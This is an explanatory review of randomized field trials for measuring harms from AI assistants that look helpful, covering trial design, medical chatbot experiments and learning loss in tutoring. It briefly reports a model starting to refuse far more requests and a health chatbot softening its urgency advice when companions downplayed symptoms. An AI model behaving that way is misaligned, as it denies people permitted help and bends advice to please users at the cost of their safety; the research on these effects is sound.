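# Randomized field deployments as a way to detect harms from AI assistants that seem helpful

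## What a randomized field deployment is and how it differs from offline evaluation

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment that randomly assigned nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey to practise with or without an AI chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot got better grades while they had it, but after the researchers took it away, they got worse grades than students who had never had one.

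In a randomized field deployment, researchers choose at random which real users get an AI assistant, or which version of it, during their ordinary study or work. An AI assistant here means a chatbot or similar tool built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The researchers follow everyone in the trial and compare the groups on outcomes such as exam grades, mistakes at work, or how well people do a task alone.

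Most testing of AI systems is offline evaluation, which means running a model on fixed prompts or simulated conversations without measuring what later happens to real users. It costs little, and a developer can repeat it on every new model. Trials with people are slow and often small. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who run such trials, which people in AI policy call "human uplift studies". The median study they discussed had 110 participants. One expert complained that reviewers ask for the same result on another model, as if a trial were a benchmark, when the researchers would have to recruit a new group of people.

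A randomized field deployment is worth the trouble because an offline test measures the model's output, and some harms don't appear there. For example, a correct algebra solution can still leave a student worse at algebra.

### Why random assignment supports a causal claim

Suppose a college wants to know whether an assistant helps or hurts exam results. Each student *i* would score $Y_i(1)$ after studying with the assistant and $Y_i(0)$ after studying without it, so the assistant's effect on that student is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) explains that nobody ever sees both scores for the same person. Researchers therefore try to estimate the average effect over a group, using other people's scores in place of the ones they can't observe.

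The result depends heavily on which students are used for comparison. The table shows an invented course with 100 students and an exam that allows no assistant. It includes the scores students would get after studying with the assistant and after studying without it, though a real researcher could not observe both for the same student.

| Students | Score after studying without the assistant | Score after studying with it | Number who choose to use it | Number who choose not to |
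|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong students | 80 | 75 | 40 | 10 |
| 50 weak students | 50 | 45 | 10 | 40 |

The assistant lowers every student's score by 5 points. But the 50 users average 69, because most of them are strong students, and the 50 non-users average 56, because most of them are weak. A dean who compared the two averages would conclude that the assistant adds 13 points.

If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant instead, each half of the course has about 25 strong and 25 weak students. The half with the assistant averages 60 and the half without it averages 65, which gives the true effect of minus 5. The dean could also have corrected the first comparison by looking at strong and weak students separately, but only because the table records strength. Real students also differ in motivation, sleep, help at home and many things that nobody recorded, and a coin toss is unrelated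 to all of them.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the standard guidance on reporting medical trials, lists this balance on known and unknown characteristics as the first advantage of random assignment. Another advantage it lists is that statisticians can work out how often luck alone would produce a gap of a given size. A small trial can still put too many strong students in one group, so the guidance suggests that researchers consider restricting the randomization in trials with fewer than about 200 people, for instance by randomizing strong and weak students separately.

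List gives four conditions for a valid estimate, and random assignment guarantees only the first, that assignment is unrelated to people's possible outcomes. Second, people must receive what they were assigned. Third, one person's assignment must not change another person's result, and the treatment must be one well-defined thing. Fourth, researchers must measure everyone's outcome, or at least not lose people for reasons connected with the treatment. These conditions are harder to meet with AI assistants. Paskov and colleagues heard about control participants who can open a chatbot on their own, which is much easier than getting hold of a trial drug, and about providers changing models in the middle of a study.

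### The terms in which trials report results

The control group consists of the people randomly assigned to go without the assistant or to use a comparison version. Their results show what would have happened anyway.

Uptake is the share of people offered an assistant who use it, and it is rarely 100%. Researchers therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between those offered the assistant and those not offered it, whether or not they used it. In the invented course, if only 60% of the strong and 60% of the weak students accept the offer, the gap on the exam shrinks from 5 points to 3. It is tempting to throw out the 40% who never opened the thing. But then the comparison is between volunteers and everybody, and the dean's mistake is back. (A formula can adjust the effect for uptake, at the price of further assumptions.)

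In a laboratory experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic with AI either allowed or forbidden. All the students then took a test without AI. Being allowed to use AI raised use of the provided ChatGPT account by about 66 percentage points. The intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being allowed to use AI whether or not a student used it, was a gain of 7.2 percentage points on the test. Contractor and Reyes argue that this may be the effect a college needs to know, since it can permit AI but cannot make students use it.

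Whether 7.2 points is a large difference depends on the test, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD) of individual scores. Here the result is 0.28 SD. Contractor and Reyes cite a survey of 747 randomized education trials in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. A benefit or harm that looks tiny on this scale can therefore be sizable compared with those in other trials.

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how much chance could have moved it. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true effect. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* includes a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. The difference was 2 percentage points in favour of GPT-4, with an interval from −4 to 8.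 The trial was too small to rule out a loss of 4 points or a gain of 8, so it does not show that GPT-4 did no harm. Anyone looking for harms should therefore read the unfavourable end of the interval before the estimate.

Preregistration means publishing a trial's plan, including its main outcome, before the trial starts. Without a published plan, researchers who measure twenty things can report only the one with a dramatic result. Stopping a trial when the results look good is just as bad. According to Hopewell and colleagues, checking the data at five interim points against the usual 5% threshold raises the false alarm rate to about 19%.

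### What researchers randomize, and what they compare

The simplest design randomizes individual people. This works less well when they sit next to each other and share answers, so researchers often randomize whole classes or instructors instead. FutureEd's *From the Field* covers a trial by Sungu, Duckworth and colleagues that randomized 193 teachers, with more than 2,800 students, in a Turkish private school chain. The sample size of such a trial is better thought of as closer to 193 than to 2,800, because one very good or very bad teacher affects a whole class.

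Researchers can also randomize tasks or periods of time. A programmer might have the assistant for some jobs and not others, or an office might have it in some weeks and not others. Each worker then serves as their own comparison, which removes a lot of noise. This works well for measuring speed and errors but badly for measuring skill, because anything a person forgets during a week with the assistant is still forgotten in the week without it, so the comparison cannot detect the loss.

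The other choice is what to compare the assistant with. People without a chatbot use a search engine or a textbook, or ask a colleague, so "no assistant" is seldom a simple comparison. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed that the effect is always relative to some other technology. Contractor and Reyes note that some education trials compare AI with a demanding alternative, such as an active-learning class. An assistant can do worse than that alternative and still be better than what most students have.

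Researchers can also compare two versions of an assistant. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), students revised essays with one of two chatbots, a structured one that questioned them about their reasoning or a general one that ran on a single tutoring prompt. Neither would write the essay for them. The researchers did not tell the students that they were comparing two chatbots, so the students' expectations are less likely to explain a difference in results. Researchers can hardly hide the comparison when half the participants have no chatbot. But a trial that only compares two versions cannot show whether either one leaves students better or worse off than having no chatbot. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by including two chatbots and a group with none.

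### Kinds of study, from benchmark to rollout

Arguments about helpful assistants that do harm draw on at least seven kinds of study, which differ in a few basic features.

| Kind of study | Real people? | Does chance assign the assistant? | Ordinary work or study? | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No | No | No | Share of fixed questions the model answers correctly |
| Simulated user | No, a model plays the user | No | No | Result of the simulated conversation |
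| Online experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Score on a set task |
| Laboratory experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Score on a set task under supervision |
| Randomized field deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grades, errors, later work without the assistant |
| A/B test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ratings or usage |
| Observational study of a staggered rollout | Yes | No | Yes | Workplace records |

The first two rows are offline evaluation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compares both with an online experiment on the same ten medical scenarios. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Some of the people using models left out symptoms,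 and others did not take up a correct suggestion. The offline tests predicted these results poorly. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions for a scenario where their human users scored below 20%. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and did poorly on different scenarios from real people.

These models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting people to describe their symptoms. It still seems clear that a benchmark can show that a model gets things wrong or praises bad work, but not what a person does with the answer.

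The online experiment has limits too. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each to think about an imagined headache. They assigned the models at random, so the causal claim is sound for that task, but a frightened person with a real headache may type something different. One advantage of experiments with set tasks is that researchers can take the assistant away at the end. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants who had just finished a workplace task had to explain the root cause of the problem without the assistant, as if their boss had asked. This detects immediate forgetting, but not the slow decline of a skill over months.

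Laboratories add supervision. Contractor and Reyes had proctors in the room and gave everyone the same 35 minutes at most, which let them ask how much students learn from a fixed amount of study time. The price is that their positive result is silent on students who use AI to finish in ten minutes and then go out. List writes the gap between a laboratory estimate and the effect in everyday life as a sum of four parts:

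$$\tau^{lab} - \tau^{\circ} = \Delta_S + \Delta_E + \Delta_A + \Delta_P$$

The four parts come from studying different people ($\Delta_S$), an artificial environment ($\Delta_E$), people's awareness of being studied ($\Delta_A$), and only some people agreeing to take part ($\Delta_P$). For a question about college students, $\Delta_S$ is probably small in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, but $\Delta_E$ probably is not.

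A randomized field deployment removes the first two parts by studying real users in their real setting. The other two remain if participants know about the trial and have to volunteer. Even a perfect deployment measures the effect only for one school or company, with one model, in one year. The term "field testing" does not always refer to a randomized field deployment. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses it for sessions in which people try out a chatbot on set scenarios, such as planning a meal, and then fill in a questionnaire. Those sessions are useful for other purposes.

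An A/B test is a company's randomized comparison of two product versions on live users. List points out that firms such as Google, Amazon and Netflix run thousands of experiments on real customers. When those customers do not know about the test, none of the four distortions applies, so an A/B test can be better than most academic work at causal inference. Its weakness is that the outcomes it measures, ratings and usage, show whether people liked a version and came back to it, not whether it did them good.

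Companies also release tools in stages without randomizing who gets them first, and researchers can study the records afterwards. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that has received the tool with the change over the same period in a group that has not. Say an office gets an assistant in March, and the share of its customers who call back with the same problem falls from 20% to 17%. Over the same period, the share falls from 20% to 14% in a second office that doesn't have the assistant. The first office would have been expected to improve by 6 points without the assistant, but it improved by 3. The estimate is therefore that the assistant raised repeat calls by 3 points, even though they fell overall.

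The claim about what "should have" happened rests on the parallel-trends assumption, that without the assistant both offices would have changed by the same amount. If managers gave the tool first to an office that was already struggling, the assumption fails, and researchers will blame the assistant for a difference caused by the managers' choice. Researchers can check whether the two offices changed in parallel before March, but not whether they would have done so afterward without the assistant. A company could remove the need for this assumption by choosing at random which offices get the assistant first, which would make the rollout a randomized field deployment. This would add very little cost because, as one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed, firms often release new technology in phases anyway when they cannot give it to everybody at once.

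## Harm that looks like help, and why offline tests might miss it

Even a perfectly randomized trial will miss a harm that nobody measures. Helpful-seeming harms from AI assistants are easy to leave unmeasured because the help that causes them looks good. The assistant writes a good answer, the user gives it five stars, or the user does better work with it, but the user or somebody else ends up worse off than they would have been without the assistant.

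The definition excludes harm from assistants that plainly work badly and harm that people cause on purpose with a good assistant. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) also distinguish misuse from unintended harm in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. Their examples of unintended harm include a person who relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off seeing a professional, and someone who trusts a model's biased judgment and makes a discriminatory hire. In the hiring example, the mistake harms a job applicant, and the user may never notice it.

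### Five things to measure

Suppose an insurer hires 300 new claims handlers. It randomly gives a third of them no assistant, a third an assistant that offers hints, and a third an assistant that writes the whole decision. After three months it collects these (invented) results. Higher is better in every row.

| What the insurer measures | No assistant | Hints | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the output: experts' score for the assistant's replies, out of 100 | – | 70 | 90 |
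| The user's rating, out of 5 | – | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Assisted performance: score on claims handled with the assistant | – | 75 | 88 |
| Unassisted performance: score on claims handled alone | 62 | 65 | 55 |
| Effect on other people: share of files the appeals team can use without redoing them | 80% | 80% | 65% |

Moving from hints to full answers raises the values in the first three rows and lowers those in the last two. Handlers who get full answers may stop reading the policies themselves. Their files would then look polished, but they couldn't explain them when the appeals team called, so the appeals team would have to start again. An insurer that looked only at the first three rows would choose full answers, and the handlers would agree.

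The harm is 7 points, the difference between the 55 that handlers with full answers score without the assistant and the 62 they would have scored if they had never had it. They score 88 with the assistant, but the 33-point gap between 88 and 55 doesn't measure the harm, because any useful tool produces a gap like that. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposal for testing AI tools that help people check facts, calls this gap the "tool-removal cost" and warns against treating it as evidence of lost skill. To tell whether these handlers got worse or merely learned less than their colleagues, the insurer would also need a comparable score from their first day.

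### The argument for trials with people

The case against relying on offline evaluation has four premises:

1. Offline tests score outputs.
2. Some harms arise only from how people respond to outputs.
3. Some harms appear only after repeated use.
4. People cannot reliably report these harms.

If all four premises are true, a model can score well on offline tests while harming its users. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens, and there is a reasonable objection to each premise.

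Ibrahim and colleagues argue that testing a model on fixed prompts works well for toxic or illegal text, because classifying the text is enough to identify the harm. But researchers who find manipulative language in a reply still don't know whether it changed a person's decision.

Newer offline tests score whole conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for example, the model Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user with a set personality and talks to the model under test for up to six turns. But simulated users still differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 paid volunteers, who played customers of an airline or a shop, with 31 simulated customers dealing with the same AI agent. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real people, separate batches of volunteers scored 92.7 against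 one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom complained about errors, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately hard ones.

Simulators may well improve, but even one that typed exactly what a person would type would have no job, body or skill to lose. The first premise should therefore be that offline tests score outputs and conversations, and the argument still holds with this change.

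### What happened when people used the medical chatbots

The clearest test of the second premise is an online experiment on medical self-assessment by Bean and colleagues at Oxford. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, where most people used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant read one or two scenarios written by doctors, for a total of 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

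| | Models given the full scenario | Simulated patients using the models | People using the models | Control group, compared with people using the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% | Better |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% | No significant difference |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot.

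The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost. In conversation with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message had only part of the necessary information. (In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later.)

A second loss, from around 70% to under 35%, occurred between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were right. People's final lists were right 38.7% of the time, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions by chance. Scoring only the transcripts would have revealed only the first loss.

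Tests with simulated patients didn't reveal the problem either. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o and ran 300 conversations. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas real people vary a lot. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better at choosing the level of care. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real people's.

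Harm has to be measured against the control group, so the drop from 95% to under 35% doesn't measure it, for the same reason that the 33-point gap at the insurer doesn't. People with a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming what might be wrong, but not detectably worse at deciding whether to call an ambulance, the choice their health would depend on. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that offline scores exaggerated the benefit of these models, but weaker evidence that the models hurt anyone, partly because the illnesses were imaginary.

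Patients don't know which details matter, so doctors interview them. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, gives the example of two people who had the same scenario, a headache caused by bleeding around the brain. One stressed how suddenly it began, and the chatbot told them to get an ambulance. The other didn't mention that, and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final one 66 times. StatsChat raises the complaint that the test was unfair to the chatbots because people left out information, but getting that information is a large part of the work a chatbot takes on when it gives medical advice.

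A better objection, and a correct one, is that failing to ask about a sudden onset is itself a fault in the output, so a tester could find it offline by sending the model vague messages. The same paper describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the product recommended a check-up within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department in more than half of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. A reviewer can recognize this as bad advice without a control group. Ibrahim and colleagues concede more generally that once an experiment with people has established that a model behavior causes harm, testers can check later models for it cheaply.

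Someone still has to run the experiment first, and its result may depend on who takes part. In the trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on set cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. So some people can make good use of a model's knowledge. A model tested alone gets the same score whether its future users are medical students or the general public, but these two experiments suggest that who uses it matters a great deal.

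### Repeated use, and what people can report

Some harms may take time to develop. Ibrahim and colleagues describe conversations in which each reply looks harmless but the repeated pattern is worrying. Someone who talks to an AI companion every day might make decisions differently after some months, even though each reply would pass a safety test. Skills also fade gradually without practice.

Some harms, however, appear quickly. Trattner reviews randomized experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people gave up sooner and did worse on their own immediately after brief help from AI. Short sessions might therefore let researchers detect such harms without waiting months, but a test right after a session can't show whether the effect lasts. At least one experiment in Trattner's review, by Karny and colleagues, found no later loss of skill.

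The longer studies in that review can't isolate the effect of AI as cleanly. One uses 30 months of records on Chinese secondary school students, and its estimates rest on assumptions about how students came to adopt AI. In another, people discussed possible misinformation with an AI over four weeks, and their accuracy on new items right after a session fell from week to week. No group went without AI for the four weeks, so the study can't show whether the AI caused the decline. The premise that some harms emerge only with repeated use is plausible, but it has less experimental support than the premise about how people respond.

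The argument needs the premise about self-reports because otherwise a company could simply ask its users. But the premise is too strong as stated. Zhou and colleagues found that real people's ratings picked up problems with efficiency and conversational flow that the automatic pass-or-fail score missed, so people can tell when an assistant is wasting their time.

Users are less able to report a loss they cannot see. A person who always has the assistant never finds out how they would do without it, and a person who knows no medicine can't judge medical advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. Ten people is a tiny sample, but the result is what one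 would expect. Self-reports can also overstate harm. As Trattner points out, people who say they think less hard when they use AI are describing an experience, and they may not have lost any skill.

None of this yet requires a field trial. Bean and colleagues needed real people, but not real patients, to find the gap between what the models knew and what their users learned. The claim about repeated use is the reason to leave the laboratory, since it is hard to pay strangers to practice a job for three months when they have no other reason to do it.

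### When is a lost skill a harm?

Hardly anyone thinks calculators harmed adults by making them slow at long division. As Trattner points out, a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. In Trattner's account, what people can do without a tool matters most when they use the tool repeatedly, the task involves something learnable, they are likely to face similar situations without equivalent help, and mistakes are costly. Most adults always have a calculator when they need one. A nine-year-old in an arithmetic lesson is in a different position, because the lesson is meant to teach the skill and later lessons build on it.

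Satellite navigation is a harder case. A driver who has followed it for ten years may be unable to cross their own city without it, though they could probably do so easily if they had used a map instead. For most drivers, this loss of skill means a few wrong turns when their phone dies, in exchange for ten years of easier driving. The same kind of loss is serious for pilots, who need their skills to keep passengers safe when the automation fails. Trattner cites work by Casner and colleagues on automated cockpits, in which skills that pilots rarely practiced had declined, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures.

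Sometimes the user never wanted to learn the task. A tenant asks an assistant to write one letter to a landlord about a deposit. Without the assistant, the tenant would have paid somebody to write it or given up on the money, and would have learned no housing law either way. Compared with those alternatives, using the assistant causes no loss of learning. Trattner uses invented figures to show why the choice of comparison matters. People who practiced checking facts with AI later score 70% alone, people who practiced without it also score 70%, and people who did something unrelated score 60%. Practicing with AI was as good as ordinary practice and 10 points better than no practice.

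The user's wishes can't settle every case, though. Many students never wanted to learn algebra, and a trainee doctor may find it tedious to interview patients. Their teachers and future patients also have an interest in whether they learn these skills, as do the student and the trainee themselves ten years later.

The most serious objection is that the help will always be available, so unassisted performance no longer matters. Suppose the assistant is available for a share *p* of the insurer's claims. Handlers with full answers then average $88p + 55(1-p)$, and handlers who never had an assistant average 62. These averages are equal when *p* is 7/33, or about 21%. If the assistant is available for 95% of claims, the handlers with full answers average 86. Each of the remaining claims would have to matter about 70 times as much as each of the others before the lost skill outweighed the gain.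 For a lot of office work, the objection is probably right.

It succeeds less often than the arithmetic suggests. Access can change without warning. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cybersecurity study when the model under test began refusing far more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. This is perhaps a minor worry, since an ordinary user can usually switch to another model. A bigger worry is that the 88 may fall, because it depends partly on handlers catching the assistant's mistakes, and they are losing the skill they need to do that. An insurer that measured assisted performance only once, in the first month, would miss the decline. This worry shrinks as assistants improve, and it disappears if an assistant becomes so reliable that a skilled handler's checking adds nothing.

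But constant availability doesn't help the appeals team. The files its members have to redo arrive precisely when the assistant is working, and more arrive the more often the handlers use it.

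## Learning loss in tutoring and study

Learning loss means learning less from study or practice with an assistant than one would have learned without it. A student who makes good progress in an hour with a chatbot still suffers a learning loss if an hour with a textbook would have taught them more. Learning loss doesn't require forgetting anything, which distinguishes it from deskilling, the decline of a skill a person already had.

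The usual explanation is that students learn from the effort of practice. For example, a student working alone to find the equation of a line parallel to another must remember that parallel lines have equal slopes, work out the slope, and notice and fix any mistakes. If a chatbot supplies the equation, the student skips all of these steps, but the worksheet looks the same or better. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites a review by Dunlosky and colleagues that ranked testing oneself, as homework exercises require, among the most effective ways to learn.

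A chatbot can also explain things, so how much a student learns doesn't depend only on effort. Contractor and Reyes distinguish AI's effect on how long a student studies from its effect on how much the student learns per minute. In an invented example, a student learns one fact a minute from a textbook and studies for 60 minutes. An assistant that explains well raises the rate to 1.2 facts a minute, but the student finishes the homework in 40 minutes and stops. The student has learned 48 facts instead of 60, even though the assistant teaches better than the textbook. If a teacher had made the student continue for the full hour, the total would have been 72. The same assistant can therefore produce a learning gain in a trial that fixes study time and a loss in one that doesn't.

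### A chatbot in the math lesson

The Turkish trial that Bastani and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 is probably the best-known evidence of learning loss. It took place in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 at one large high school in the fall of 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper on the trial, describes four 90-minute sessions per class, which covered about 15% of the semester's math curriculum.

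In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, the only part of the session that differed among the three groups. Finally, they put away their laptops, books and notes and took an exam in which each problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

The control group practiced with textbooks and notes. A second group also had laptops with GPT Base, a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4 with a short instruction to help the student solve the problem. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and screen but a much longer prompt. Teachers at the school supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes for the prompt, which told the model to give hints but never the full solution. The school already placed students in classes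 at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to a group. Outside graders marked the students' papers.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score | Exam difference from control group, with 95% interval | How students thought they had done, compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% | – | – |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% | −5.4 points (−9.7 to −1.1) | No worse |
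| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% | −0.4 points (−2.9 to 2.1) | Better |

(The scores for the two chatbot groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect, and the intervals follow from the published standard errors.)

In relative terms, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The interval for the plain chatbot's effect on exam scores runs from a loss of about 1 point to about 10, so the trial is better evidence that a loss occurred than of how big it was. The trial also can't rule out a 3-point loss for the guarded tutor, which would be more than half of the plain chatbot's estimated effect. It's a little disappointing that students with the guarded tutor did more than twice as well in practice but learned no more than students with a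 textbook.

The trial's surveys would not have raised concern about learning loss. Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had done worse or learned less than the others, and students with the guarded tutor significantly overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

### Copied answers or wrong answers?

Bastani and colleagues sent the plain GPT-4 chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time. So there are two possible explanations for the loss. The chatbot's mistakes may have taught students wrong methods, or students may have copied answers without thinking about them.

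Because the practice and exam problems were paired, the researchers could test whether the chatbot's wrong methods had misled students. If they had, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot got wrong. The chatbot's faulty reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. An answer with an arithmetic error lowered a student's practice score about as much as one with faulty reasoning, though arithmetic errors were much rarer. High school students can usually spot an arithmetic error if they read the solution, so it seems many didn't read it.

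This is fairly good, though indirect, evidence for copying. The comparison between the two chatbots doesn't help much, because the guarded tutor differed from the plain one both in having the right solutions and in withholding them. Random assignment shows that these differences together prevented most of the harm, but not which one was responsible.

Whether wrong answers or copying caused the learning loss matters more now than it did in 2023, because current models rarely fail at high school math. Any loss from wrong answers should have mostly disappeared, but better models make copying more attractive.

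*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. It reports three online randomized experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the two on fractions, the assistant was GPT-5, and the researchers gave it the solution to every problem in advance, so its answers were accurate.

In the first experiment, 354 people received a flat $2.60 to work through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had the assistant in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. Everyone did the same last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision to stop trying.

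The researchers point out a flaw in this comparison. To screen out people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This worked as intended in the control group, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions asked GPT-5 and stayed in. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the more skilled part of the control group was compared with nearly all of the AI group.

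In the second experiment, with 667 new people, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the assistant appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar with some worked solutions, which disappeared when the assistant did. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could have been due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, fit the general pattern of worse unassisted work and more giving up.

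The second experiment is more reliable. It found a loss of 0.20 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.36), about the same as in Turkey, even though its assistant made no mistakes. This strengthens the case that copying was the problem. Its evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker. In both fraction experiments, skipped problems account for about half of the gap in problems solved, so some of the apparent learning loss may reflect irritation at losing the assistant among people who had no reason to care about fractions.

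Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The other 12%, who reported not using the assistant at all, solved 89%. GPT-5 can't have made them better than the control group, so they were presumably more able or more motivated from the start, although the three-question pretest showed no significant difference. Because people chose how to use the assistant, similar differences could explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

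### Students who learned more with AI

A laboratory experiment by Contractor and Reyes at Middlebury College in Vermont found a learning gain from an ordinary chatbot without guardrails. Undergraduates studied blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and wrote a 500-word essay on their topic. Access to AI (mostly GPT-4o) raised their scores on a test right afterward by 7.2 percentage points.

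A week later, the researchers gave the students an unannounced second test and essay, both without AI. Students who'd had access to AI earlier scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the test than the control group's 50%, a gain of 0.21 SD. If AI access had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Graders also rated their new essays 0.24 SD better, with similar uncertainty.

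The smaller, later result is more trustworthy because nobody broke the rules against outside help in the second session. During the first test, students in the AI group broke these rules more often, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD.

One reason these students gained when the Turkish students lost may be that they asked for different things. In the chat logs, 56% of the students allowed to use AI had it explain concepts, and only 29% had it draft text. Students with access spent about 33 minutes in total, the same as those without, but they spent somewhat less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. The task probably mattered as well. A student can finish an algebra problem by copying the answer, but a student who has half an hour to study before a test has some reason to learn what carbon capture is. The students also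 differed, since those at Middlebury were older than the Turkish students and attended a selective college.

A research assistant read the logs and sorted the AI users by how they had used it. The 9% who had AI do the work for them handed in first essays that graders rated 1.5 SD better than the control group's. A week later, their unaided essays were 0.14 SD worse than the control group's. This is what one would expect if delegating work prevents learning, but the group was only about seven students, and they chose to delegate rather than being assigned to. The 61% who used AI only to work alongside them kept most of their advantage on the test.

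Students with access to AI judged its effect more accurately than the students in Turkey had. They guessed that it had raised their score on the later test by 3.0 points. Control students guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect.

### Tutors that students don't use

A school might respond by offering a tutor that coaches students and refuses to give answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested one in *One Click Away* (2026), for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They describe their trial as the largest and longest of an AI tutor in public schools. A University of Maryland trial of a course tutor was also large, with 2,379 undergraduates.

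One or two of the three grades in each school were chosen at random. Students in those grades who were behind in math used Khan Academy, an online practice site, during the daily remedial sessions they already attended. They could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software without a conversational tutor.

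Math scores rose by 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved, which lowers the average effect. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full second year of participation raised scores by 0.14 SD. The program caused no learning loss and produced a modest gain, at a cost of about $15 per student per year. But earlier research had found about the same benefit per hour of practice on Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

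Students' limited use of Khanmigo may explain this result. Message records from the second year show that nearly all students (96%) tried it, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% included a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leadership has since called the tutor "a non-event" for most students.

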